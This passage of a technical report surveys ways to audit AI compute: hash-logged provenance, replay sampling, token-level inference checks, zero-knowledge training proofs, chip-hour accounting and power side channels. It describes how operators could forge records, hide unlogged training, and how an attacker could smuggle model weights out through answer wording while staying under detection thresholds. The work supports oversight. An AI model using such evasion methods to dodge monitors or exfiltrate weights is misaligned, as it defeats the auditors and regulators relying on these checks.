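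The parties could make a job depend on a ledger entry. For example, a manufacturer could build chips that start a large run only after receiving proof that the ledger records it. A receipt from an ordinary log would work as well, because the protection would come from the chip's refusal to start. Either version would fail if the company bypassed the lock or used other chips.

Reed and Dunaway accept that a blockchain can't secure data by itself and that security staff still have to respond to what it records. Their claim about insiders holds only for changes to the records.

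### Personal data and erasure

The permanence that protects the record can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to have personal data corrected or erased, and a public chain has no operator who can do either. The final version of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* is dated 7 July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, it changes little from the April 2025 draft and rejects difficulty of complying on a blockchain as an excuse for not following the law.

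The Board's summary of the draft says organisations should generally keep personal data off the chain, apart from the identifiers that a transaction needs. EDPB (2025) recommends storing a hash or commitment on the chain and the data elsewhere, where its holder can correct or delete it. Organisations also have to set a retention period, and must explain why it is necessary if they want to keep personal data for the whole life of the blockchain. Arthur Cox's *Personal Data on the Chain* adds that the Board strongly discourages plain text and recommends encryption, salted or keyed hashes, or commitments. The law firm notes that deleting data from a chain is technically possible but often not feasible in practice.

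Anchoring fits this advice best, because the company can still delete a withdrawn note and its salt while the root stays on the chain. If the company put an unsalted hash of each note on the chain, anyone with a suspected copy could check at any time in the future whether that patient's note was in the dataset. Hashes of personal data can still count as personal data, so the company would have to assess even the anchored version.

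Query embeddings are riskier still, because a ledger copies them to nodes around the world and better attacks on them may appear later. Encrypted queries are also at risk, because someone may later steal the key or break the cipher. The company should keep both in erasable storage and put only their salted hashes in the log.

A permissioned ledger makes it clearer who has to answer a patient's request. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) defends its preference for permissioned blockchains on the grounds that they make it easier to allocate responsibilities under the GDPR. The members can also agree in advance on a procedure for deletion. But if each of fifteen authorities holds the full records, all fifteen have to carry out the deletion, and the auditor has to be able to tell an agreed deletion from tampering.

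Shaikh and colleagues put only hashes on their ledger and used no patient data, yet they changed "GDPR-compliant" in their title to "privacy-preserving" because they hadn't done a formal assessment. Mushkani points out that a traceable record can conflict with a participant's right to withdraw, even in an ordinary log. Before writing the first record, an operator therefore has to decide what it may later need to erase. Mistakes are much easier to correct in the operator's own storage than on a public chain.

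## Tracing a model or a design back through its jobs

An auditor often starts with a job's output and has to trace its origin. Suppose a doctor gets a summary from the company's clinical service in April, and it contains a sentence from another hospital's notes. The record of that day's queries leads to the model that wrote the summary, but the notes appear only in the record of the fine-tuning job six weeks earlier.

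An auditor can connect two jobs when one job's output hash is the other's input hash. Jobs and the hashes they share form a network called a provenance graph.

### From one answer back to the training data

This table puts the clinical fine-tuning job, FT-0317, among the jobs before and after it. The hashes are again invented.

| Job | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DS-0001, preparing web text | Raw files 61fa0c3d | Token dataset a90e57b2 |
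| PT-0002, pre-training | Token dataset a90e57b2 | Weights 7be19c04 |
| DS-0288, cleaning clinical notes | Hospital export b7720de9 | Notes e40d3f1a |
| FT-0317, fine-tuning | Weights 7be19c04, notes e40d3f1a | Weights 52d8f71b |
| DP-0051, deployment | Weights 52d8f71b | Service configuration f3186ac4 |
| IN-1904, one day of queries | Service configuration f3186ac4, queries 2d95e7c0 | Answers 88c41b6f |

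The auditor works backwards from the summary:

1. The doctor supplies the summary, and the company supplies its salt and an inclusion proof. The auditor checks that the summary belongs under the root 88c41b6f, in IN-1904.
2. IN-1904 used the service configuration f3186ac4. The auditor searches the log for the job that produced this hash and finds DP-0051.
3. DP-0051 used the weights 52d8f71b, which came from FT-0317.
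4. FT-0317 had two inputs, so the trail splits. The starting weights lead to PT-0002 and then to the web text, while the notes lead to DS-0288 and then to the hospital export.
5. No job produced the raw files or the export, so the auditor asks the company for both and for evidence of where it got them.

The auditor can also work forwards. If a court rules that the company had no right to the export, the auditor looks for every job that used b7720de9, then every job that used those jobs' outputs, and so on until the list includes every affected model.

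Salt complicates both searches, because when a dataset is used in another job, the company has to reuse its salt for the hashes to match. Model weights don't need salt to prevent guessing, because nobody can guess billions of numbers, but anyone can recognise the unsalted hash of a published model.

Suppose the log has no record of PT-0002, so no job in it produced the weights 7be19c04. The company may have downloaded the model, trained it before the rules took effect, lost the record or hidden the job, and the auditor can't tell which from the log alone. A rule could require an import record that names the source of every input no logged job produced. If the company says it downloaded the model, the auditor can then compare the hash with one the publisher signed.

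Even an unbroken trail shows only that the records name the same files, not that the jobs used them.

### What software standards already record

Software developers have a similar problem. A build server turns reviewed source code into the program that users install, and an attacker can interfere during the build. Raucle (2026), a company that promotes its own provenance format for AI, credits three steps with making builds traceable: a common format called in-toto, the signing service Sigstore with its public log, and adoption by major distributors such as PyPI, npm and GitHub. But a distributor's support doesn't mean that every package it carries has a record.

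An in-toto attestation is a signed statement with two main parts. The first lists the hashes of the files the statement covers, and the second gives details in a format that suits the task. (Attestation here means any signed claim about a file, whether or not special hardware made it.) For a training job, the first part would identify the final weights, and the second would identify the dataset, code and starting weights.

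SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies those details for software builds. The record lists the build service, the settings and the inputs. Build level 1 requires only that a record exist. At level 2, a hosted service signs it, and at level 3 the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps, which would stop a training script from signing a false record. But SLSA requires only a best effort to list every input, even at level 3, so a record that left out the clinical notes could still comply. SLSA also has no standard field for the compute used.

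Model signing is simpler. The Open Source Security Foundation's tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, either with the publisher's own key or through Sigstore. Anyone who downloads the model can check that the publisher signed those exact weights. The signature doesn't record the data or the earlier model behind the weights, so it could confirm the source of an imported model but not trace it any further back.

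SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), the IETF draft that TRACE uses, specifies how the log works. An issuer submits a signed statement, and the log's keeper checks it against a registration policy and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. SCITT deliberately leaves it to others to define what the statements contain.

A company could therefore put an in-toto statement about a training job into a SCITT log without new cryptography. It would still need an agreed set of fields for describing training jobs, and someone would have to require that the list of inputs be complete.

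### From a design tool to a DNA order

Biological designs also go through several steps. A researcher might generate a protein with an AI model, edit it in a second program, convert it to a DNA sequence in a third and send the result to a DNA supplier. When an order resembles nothing in nature, screening may be inconclusive, and the supplier then has to start a slow exchange with the customer or fill the order without knowing the context, as NTI's *Improving Biosecurity through Metadata Capture* explains.

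In a June 2026 paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Berke and colleagues propose sending the design with a trustworthy audit trail that works across design tools. The trail combines structured records of the design's history with hash chaining, signatures from hardware-bound keys and an append-only log. The DNA supplier could then check where a sequence came from before making it, and others could reproduce the steps.

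NTI's *A Proposal for Biodesign Metadata Exchange for Use in Biosecurity* (2025), written with the software company Lattice Automation, specifies the history in more detail. For each operation, the tool records what the user did, the resulting change, the time, the user and the tool. There is no compute threshold, and even deleting one letter counts as an operation. A separate file contains the history and a hash of the design file. The supplier checks the hash, then uses the recorded changes to reconstruct earlier versions. This could reveal, for instance, that an unfamiliar protein started out as a known toxin.

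Replaying the steps can also reveal that one is missing. NTI illustrates its format with the sequence ATTTAGCAATTTG and seven operations that supposedly turn it into CCGATAATG. Two of these rewrite letters at stated positions, and the others import, cut, insert or delete. Following them gives nine letters that end in CAATG, but the printed result ends in TAATG. The mismatch is presumably a mistake in the example, which NTI calls highly stylised. In a real order, a supplier who found the same mismatch would know that the history was incomplete.

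Reconstruction conflicts with secrecy, though. NTI suggests that, to protect trade secrets, a record could show that letters 10 to 20 were deleted without disclosing them. The supplier then couldn't restore the earlier version, because the deleted letters would be missing from both files.

The two proposals differ most in how they protect the history. NTI recognises that a user could add a pathogen gene outside the tool, recompute the hash and insert the new hash in the file. It therefore has the tool encrypt or sign the file on export, and assumes that nobody has compromised the tool. The encryption example in its software library uses AES in CBC mode, which hides the file's contents but doesn't by itself detect changes to them. A desktop program also has to keep its key on the user's computer, where the user can look for it. Binding the key to hardware, as in the RAND proposal, would keep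 it out of the user's reach, but the supplier would also need an attestation of the program that uses the key.

### Who runs the log, who pays and who reads it

Berke and colleagues consider the cryptographic parts mature and think three other obstacles matter more: no governance structure exists to operate the shared infrastructure, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and institutions have little capacity to review the records and act on them.

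Someone has to run the log, keep a list of approved tools and keys, and settle disputes. Even NTI's simpler design needs some of this, because a supplier has to know which public key belongs to which tool. Berke and colleagues want policymakers to commission a design for this governance before anyone invests further in the technology.

The burden of keeping records depends on how a laboratory works. A company that does everything on one commercial platform could get its records automatically. It would be much harder for an innocent university project that NTI describes. A researcher downloads one DNA sequence from a public database, copies others from a PDF and edits the combination for 18 months. A student then inherits the project, renames everything and asks a colleague to fix some problems before ordering. If suppliers treated an incomplete history as suspicious, this group would face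 more questions than a criminal who had carefully kept his records in order.

Suppliers also compete for orders. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that American screening is largely voluntary and that a supplier who skips it may win the order. A supplier who demanded audit trails would likewise risk losing orders to one who didn't. The proposed Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, but it wouldn't establish an operator for a shared log.

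NTI suggests automatic review rules, such as flagging a design that has too few operations, operations in an unusual order or edits from a forbidden user. These rules could save reviewers time, but a program can generate a plausible number of edits at plausible intervals. Someone who understands the biology would still have to read the difficult cases.

I would put more weight on the technical problems than Berke and colleagues do.

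Hash chains and public logs work well for software partly because hosted services do many of the builds. Design tools often run on researchers' own computers and don't yet share a canonical form. For example, NTI notes that one tool might export a sequence in capitals and another in lower case.

Support for the general idea is growing. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) rated ways to reduce biological risks from AI by projected feasibility and impact, and prioritised seven strategies. One was screening metadata or audit logs before DNA synthesis. Berke also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't an independent endorsement of the RAND proposal.

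### Breaks in the trail

Some breaks leave a visible gap, where an input has no recorded source. Others leave a trail that looks whole:

| Break | When the auditor sees a gap | When the trail looks whole |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion of weights | Nobody logged the conversion | The operator lists the converted weights as the direct output of training |
| Merging of models | Nobody logged the merge | The record names only one of the parent models |
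| Copied output | The new history starts with an unexplained import | The user enters the copy as an original design |
| Distillation | The training data has no recorded source | The record describes the other model's answers as ordinary text |
| Unlogged early steps | The earliest weights have no recorded source | The operator invents a record that claims to have produced them |

Companies routinely convert models from one format to another. To serve the clinical model more cheaply, the company might round its weights from two bytes each to half a byte, which would shrink the file to 4 GB. The new file's hash won't resemble 52d8f71b, although the model will behave almost the same. If the company logs the conversion with the program and settings it used, the auditor can usually repeat it and compare the hashes.

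Merging combines two models of the same design, for example by averaging their weights, so that weights of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.4. A record that names only one parent model still looks complete. An auditor who tried to repeat the merge would notice the omission, but not if the company had logged the merge as a fine-tuning run, which is much harder to repeat.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The job never loads the other model's weights, so the log doesn't list their hash among the starting weights. If the answers came from the company's own logged service, the auditor might match them to inference records, but reformatting the text would break the match. If they came from a competitor's service, the matching hashes would be in the competitor's log. If the log had a field for the source of synthetic data, a developer who omitted the source would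 be making a false statement, but the omission would be no easier to detect.

An operator can also cover an early gap with an invented pre-training record, since it can copy the required hash into the output field. The order of entries may reveal this. If the operator invents PT-0002 only after an auditor asks about it, witnessed roots will show that the record entered the log after FT-0317, the job that supposedly depended on it. An operator that planned ahead could avoid this by logging the invented record first.

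A user needs no technical skill to paste a sequence from one design tool into another and leave its history behind, just as the researcher in NTI's example innocently copied sequences from a PDF. A watermark in the design itself could link a copied protein to the tool that made it. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. Watermarking can't help trace designs from tools that don't use it.

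*Synthesis Tamper-evident Attestation and Molecular Provenance (STAMP)* proposes marking the physical DNA. A synthesis machine with a secure signing device would write a 120-letter barcode into a non-coding part of every piece of DNA it made. The barcode would show that the DNA came from a registered, untampered machine and that nobody had significantly changed it since. Each letter is one of four, so the barcode can hold at most 240 bits, less than half the length of an Ed25519 signature. That leaves no room for the design's history, so an investigator who traced a sample to a machine would still need the machine's order records.

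## Checking a record against the computation itself

A validly signed and witnessed record can still be false. For the clinical fine-tuning job, the company could hash 100,000 harmless notes, train on the hospital's notes instead, and log the hash of the resulting weights. To catch this, the auditor has to repeat the computation:

1. After a witness has signed a root that covers the record, the auditor picks FT-0317.
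2. The company opens the commitments by handing over the notes, starting weights, code, configuration and salts.
3. The auditor hashes each item and compares it with the record.
4. The two sides rerun the job, or part of it, on a machine that both accept.
5. The auditor compares the result with the logged final weights, 52d8f71b.

The harmless notes would pass step 3 but produce the wrong weights in step 5, while the hospital's notes would produce the right weights but fail step 3. The replay would cost about €3 in chip time, the same as the original job.

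The machine for rerunning the job is harder to agree on, because the company fears that the auditor will copy its weights and the auditor fears that the company has rigged the hardware. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, proposes rerunning jobs on air-gapped machines, which have no connection to any outside network. The design separates these machines from small, simple components that hash data, compare results and control what information gets out. Only those components need the strictest security. Such plans are at an early stage. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post that describes a similar system for rival states, is by its own description a working draft.

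### How many records to replay

An auditor can't replay every job, because that would take as much computing as the operator used. Suppose a share f of the records is false and the auditor picks k at random. Each pick is true with probability 1 − f, so all k are true with probability (1 − f)^k, and the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the records are false, 300 replays will find at least one with a probability of about 95%. The number needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the size of the log:

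| Share of records that are false | Replays for a 95% chance | Replays for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Sampling works badly against a single false record. In a log of a million records, 300 replays would have a 0.03% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take 950,000 replays. That record may be for the forbidden training run the scheme is meant to catch. The auditor can reduce this risk by replaying every job above some size and sampling only the rest, but the clinical job is so small that it would only be sampled. For small jobs, a specific reason to suspect one record, such as the hospital's complaint, helps the auditor far more than hundreds of random picks.

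### Choosing after the operator has committed

If the operator knows in advance which records the auditor will replay, it can make those true and falsify the others. Lin and Zhang, who designed the market for AI inference among strangers, therefore let a public random value choose. Take R as the receipt for a job, ρ as the random value and p as the audit rate. The auditor replays the job if

H(label ‖ H(R) ‖ ρ) / 2^256 < p

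Dividing the hash by 2^256 gives a number between 0 and 1. With an audit rate of 0.001, any result below 0.001, such as 0.0004, leads to a replay. The job's signed description specifies the round of public randomness before the job starts, so the market's operator can't wait for a more convenient one. The random value is published only after the deadline for logging the receipt, which prevents the worker from adjusting the receipt to escape an audit. Because anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards, the operator also can't secretly spare a favoured worker.

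In Lin and Zhang's market, a worker caught cheating loses all the earnings it is still owed. They calculate that if the market holds back a week's pay and a replay detects 90% of cheating, about 0.3 replays per worker per day would make cheating unprofitable, whether the worker does 200 or 20,000 jobs a day. They assume that cheating on a job never gains the worker more than the job's price. That is reasonable for a worker who secretly runs a smaller model, but a company that hides a forbidden training run could gain far more than any payment an auditor could withhold.

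False accusations also limit the scheme. If honest workers will tolerate losing at most 1% of their income to mistaken verdicts, a replay that detects 90% of cheating must wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of honest jobs. If it wrongly flagged 1%, no audit rate would both deter cheating and keep honest workers.

### Why honest replays differ

A replay can easily flag an honestly recorded job, because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

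AI chips round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, other users' requests can also affect which sub-networks a token reaches. A tiny difference can change the choice between two nearly equal tokens, and every later token is then based on different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model always took the highest-scoring token, yet the runs produced 80 different answers. An auditor who compared hashes of those answers would have repeatedly accused an honest operator.

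Engineers can remove much of this variation with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the number of requests. If the auditor then uses the same model, software and type of chip, the replay should match exactly, so comparing hashes works. Karvonen and colleagues agree that this makes checking simple, but they expect real services to use too many kinds of chips and software to rely on it.

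### Testing an answer token by token

Their alternative to comparing hashes of answers is Token-DiFR. The operator opens the output commitment, which fixes the exact text, and the auditor tests whether the declared model could have written that text.

The test uses the random seed from the job record. Many services choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines those random numbers, so the auditor can recreate them and measure the gap between the highest total and the logged token's total. Suppose the auditor's totals for the next word are 9.10 for "mild", 9.08 for "slight" and 4.00 for "severe". If the logged answer has "slight", the gap of 0.02 could be a rounding error, but the gap of 5.10 for "severe" is too large for that. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest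 runs. Because the text already exists, the model can process all of it in one pass, at three to five times the throughput of generating it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, generating about a million tokens for each of nine setups per model. When the operator had run the model as claimed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly on replay. When the operator had secretly rounded the weights to four bits, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish its output from honest output almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as rounding the model's working memory to eight bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The operator does no extra computation but has to log the seed and sampling settings.

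The test was weaker when the honest runs came from several kinds of chips, and for the 30-billion-parameter model it did not reliably detect a small increase in temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. One widely used software package also differed from the others about as much as the eight-bit rounding did. The auditor and operator therefore have to agree beforehand on which software an honest run may use.

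In a second method, Activation-DiFR, the operator also stores a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. Two tokens are then enough to detect four-bit rounding. But an operator could write any text, run it through the declared model and store genuine fingerprints, so this method alone can't show that the model generated the text.

An attacker can also exploit any tolerance for rounding. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this would help an attacker who has taken over a server and hides the model's weights in the wording of its answers. Their system keeps every input, output and seed in an append-only log, and an isolated server replays a secret random sample. About 2% of tokens had more than one acceptable choice. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, they calculate that an undetected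 attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

Rinberg and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of under 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in the main text. If the rate is per token, replaying a million tokens would raise up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. The two research teams also overlap, so neither result is an independent check on the other.

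### Proving a sample without sharing the model

Token-DiFR requires the auditor to run the model, which many companies won't allow. With *IMMACULATE*, the company keeps the weights and proves facts about a few answers:

1. For each token, the server records the scores of the leading candidates and gives the user a commitment to them. This takes about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models.
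2. The auditor sends questions as an ordinary user and reveals its identity only after it has the answers.
3. For those answers, the company recomputes the scores at full precision, forcing the model to make the same choices, and proves how far the recorded scores were from the recomputed ones.

On LLaMA3-70B, the gap was large for 0.017% of tokens from an honest server, 1.7% from a server that used eight-bit numbers, and 11% from a server that substituted the 8-billion-parameter version. Judging single requests is harder. The test caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of requests run with eight-bit numbers and between 42% and 99% of those run on a substituted model, depending on the model and the questions.

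An auditor can make up for low detection rates by running many checks. If a replay detects a false record only with probability d, the sampling formula becomes 1 − (1 − f × d)^k. When the server cheats on 10% of requests and a replay has a 1% chance of detecting a false record, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of at least one detection. *IMMACULATE* assumes cheating on at least 10% of requests, which fits a company that wants to cut costs. If a server cheated on only one request in a thousand, the same chance of detection would take about 300,000 checks.

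Recording the scores reduced the server's throughput by 0.3% to 1%. The proofs ran 400 to 900 times slower than normal inference, though the company needs only a few thousand of them. In the experiments, each proof was a calculation inside a TEE on an ordinary processor, so an operator who had extracted that processor's attestation key could forge the proof. The researchers estimated a false-alarm rate of under one in 100,000, but they extrapolated it from a few thousand requests, too few to measure such a low rate directly.

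Storing the scores could be expensive. In the 100,000-chip data centre from the cost estimates, 1 KB per token adds up to 6,300 PB a year, five times as much as the original messages, and the drives would cost about €110 million. *IMMACULATE* lets the server delete the scores if nobody asks for an audit in time. With a one-week limit, the drives would cost about €2.2 million, but an investigator who arrived a month later would find the scores deleted.

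### Replaying a training run

Research on checking inference is further along than research on checking training. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, proving which model is running appears feasible with current methods. The report lists evidence about training as a direction for future research.

The auditor can replay selected segments of a training run, as in Shavit's proposal, with each segment running from one logged checkpoint to the next. The cost depends on the length of the segments. The six-week run on 5,000 chips has 1,008 hourly segments. If 1% of them are false, the auditor has to replay about 260 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That takes about a quarter of the run's chip time and costs €2.6 million at €2 per chip-hour.

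With one-minute segments, 300 replays would cost only €50,000, but storing a full 1.4 TB checkpoint every minute would require 85 PB of drives, which would cost about €1.5 million. The operator could instead store hourly checkpoints, log a hash every minute, and retrain from the last stored checkpoint to reach the chosen minute. Each replay would then take half an hour on average, and 300 of them would also cost about €1.5 million.

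Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of check in 2021 as "proof-of-learning". The trainer saves checkpoints and the order of the data, and the checker reruns the steps that changed the weights most, accepting small differences from the saved results. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues forged such proofs with less computation than honest training takes. They made up checkpoints and altered the training data until each checkpoint seemed to lead to the next. A dataset root in a witnessed log makes this harder, because the forger has to prepare the altered data before the declared start of training.

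Requiring an exact match would also remove the tolerance that forgers exploit. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s. Making the training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Large runs often also split each layer's calculations across the chips in a server, and the repeatable settings they tested for this cut the speed of one kind of exchange between chips by 64% to 89%. They expect custom software to fix this but haven't built it.

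Even then, some replays of honest work will fail. Chips occasionally make undetected calculation errors, about one every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours according to research that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. At that rate, the example run of five million chip-hours would have 50 to 500 errors. If each one changed the weights, between 5% and 40% of the hourly segments would fail an exact replay, compared with less than 1% of one-minute segments. The auditor therefore needs a way to tell errors from fraud, and none exists yet.

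### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the auditor check training without seeing the data, the weights or the model's design. The proof is a short file that the operator generates with a program. Anyone can test the file, and it has a negligible chance of passing unless the operator did the calculation correctly on the committed data.

Earlier systems were much too slow for training. One of them, zkLLM, takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. They also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the chips' actual arithmetic, but only at sampled points:

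1. Before training, the operator publishes a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the operator proves that it ran one training step on them correctly.
3. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots over six sets of intermediate values in each layer, while a separate device hashes the traffic between servers.
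4. Once those roots are fixed, the auditor picks a step and some positions within it. The operator reruns the step on its own chips and proves that the values at those positions are correct and match the roots.

Each proof can also carry a running total of compute and fail if the total exceeds a declared limit. A regulator could then enforce a compute threshold without learning how the company designed its model.

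The sampling formula also applies inside each step. An auditor who samples 4,605 positions has only a 10^−20 chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the values, and a 1% chance of missing one that affects 0.1% of them. The device on the network helps here by giving the auditor a traffic record independent of the operator, though it can't record traffic between chips inside the same server.

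Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim a single-digit-percent overhead for the trainer, although their table gives 2% to 10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of this overhead comes from making the training repeatable, and most of the rest from computing the Merkle roots. They estimate that proving one complete step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. For a run of 100,000 steps, they suggest proving ten complete steps and doing thousands of smaller checks, which would cost about $326,000 in total, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget.

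The storage estimate of 81 TB covers the weights from only the last 100 steps. At one second per step, the rate assumed elsewhere in the paper, the auditor would have less than two minutes to challenge a step before its weights were deleted. To allow later challenges, the operator would have to keep the weights from every step, about 81 PB, or retrain from older checkpoints.

So far, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured the cost of repeatable training and the speed of exchanges between chips. The proving costs are calculations, and nobody has built the whole system. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems:

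| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | Checking large multiplications with fewer samples; shrinking the proof of each operation; proving the backward pass |
| Repeatable training | Faster repeatable software for the attention layers; support for several makes of chip |
| Independent evidence | An open-hardware network device; matching its traffic to the computed values that the operator committed to; observing traffic inside servers; telling chip errors from fraud |
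| Wider coverage | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; training across several data centres |
| Tools | Converting ordinary training code into the required specification |

They call proving the backward pass the riskiest of these. Nobody has yet done it in the chips' own arithmetic for a complete language model, even one with a million parameters, and a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. The coverage gaps matter for current models, since many large ones use mixtures of experts and most go through reinforcement learning after the first training run. Other work is also at the planning stage. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding request for research on proving how much compute a training run used, proposes mainly theoretical work and leaves the prototypes to a separate team.

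## Work that never reaches the log, and records nobody reads

Replay can expose a false record, but if the company runs the clinical fine-tuning job and never logs it, the auditor has no record to check. The signatures in the log are all still valid, the consistency proofs still work, and every replayed job still gives the recorded result. Replaying 3,000 jobs instead of 300 doesn't help, because the auditor can only pick jobs that are in the log.

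To find work missing from the log, the auditor has to start from the hardware. If it knows where the chips are, it can ask how they were used all month and compare the answer with the log. This comparison misses any job the company runs in a data centre the auditor doesn't know about.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

In resource accounting, the auditor takes the most work a cluster could have done and subtracts the work they can confirm. The operator has to explain the rest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* relies on the same reasoning: once the auditor has checked enough declared work, the operator would have had no time or free chips left for hidden work.

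Take the cluster of 5,000 H100s over a 30-day month, with invented figures for its use:

| Item | Calculation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5,000 chips × 720 hours | 3,600,000 |
| Declared work, checked by sampling | From the log | −3,240,000 |
| Maintenance | From repair records | −100,000 |
| Faults | 72 faults × 5,000 chips × 15 minutes | −90,000 |
| Remainder | | 170,000 |
| Allowance for idle time | 3% of capacity | −108,000 |
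| Unexplained | | 62,000 |

The number of faults is based on the tap paper's estimate of one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 96 a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. The example assumes each fault stops the whole cluster for 15 minutes.

At half the chips' peak speed, 62,000 chip-hours provide about 1.1 × 10^23 operations. That is 1% of the EU's compute threshold, but enough for about 46,000 jobs the size of the clinical one. The accounting can therefore rule out a hidden frontier training run in that month, but not a small job on forbidden data. An operator that filled the idle allowance with hidden work every month would gain about 2.3 × 10^24 operations a year.

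The speed of the declared jobs matters even more. Suppose the company reports that its jobs ran at 40% of peak speed when they really ran at 50%. The declared work took 2,592,000 chip-hours instead of 3,240,000, which leaves 648,000 for undeclared work, about ten times the unexplained amount. Nine months of this would be enough for a 10^25-operation run. The auditor must therefore check how efficiently the chips worked as well as how long they were busy.

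Replay can help detect work that never reaches the log. In the system overview from MIRI, Naci Cankaya suggests using it to measure how fully a job used the chips' arithmetic units. The auditor would then simulate the hardware and compare the result with the number of tokens or training updates the cluster produced. The overview is a draft that covers this method in two short paragraphs and refers to other researchers' unpublished work. In another approach, secure hardware on each chip would account for the chip's compute, so that an operator could prove it had not done certain work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the wider programme behind that idea as still in early design.

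### Measuring electrical current

Sensors on a chip's power supply could help the auditor find out what happened in the unexplained hours. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests software that classifies five-second recordings of a chip's current. One rule treats deep dips in the current as a sign of training. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the rule relabelled none of the 170 genuine inference recordings or 250 non-AI recordings as training.

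The rule gave no false alarms on those recordings because of how the researchers set the threshold, so they also calibrated the rule on some recordings and tested it on others. Even if 420 independent tests produced no errors, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.7%. At a rate of 0.5%, checking each of 5,000 chips once an hour would produce 25 false alarms an hour.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electrical current supplied to an Nvidia H200 to check declared work. The method depends on training and inference remaining distinguishable, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the difference may shrink as the two converge.

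### Cankaya's system overview

Cankaya's draft for MIRI combines resource accounting with other checks in a system meant for an arms-control agreement between rival states. It has to work with existing chips and cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The main parts work as follows:

1. Network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, which could be as small as a few hundred. The operator keeps the originals and a manifest of which hashes belong to which file or answer.
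2. The auditor later picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the originals into isolated machines inside its own data centre. The operator, the auditor and a third party each trust one of at least three small clusters there. The clusters recompute the work and have to agree before any verdict leaves the room.
3. Resource accounting compares the confirmed work with the hardware's capacity.
4. Memory wiping, an optional addition, clears out anything the operator may have left on the machines. The auditor fills the memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen parts of it back within a time limit. If the machine can return them, it has no room left for a hidden model.

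The time limit stops a machine from fetching the answer from elsewhere. Local memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds, while a request to another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can reliably tell the two apart. Wiping also interrupts normal work, and Cankaya expects it to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for their solid-state drives.

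The draft assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so checking only a sample can still work. The state fails if the auditor catches it even once. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 5% chance of detection, that loss would have to be more than 20 times the expected gain.

### False alarms and other objections

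Commenters on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the forum version of the draft, objected that this calculation works only if an alarm means cheating. Some checks use AI inspectors to judge what a job was for, and these will sometimes flag honest work. If they screened a million jobs a day and wrongly flagged 0.01%, the auditor would have 100 false alarms to investigate daily. Auditors who got used to dismissing false alarms could dismiss a real one.

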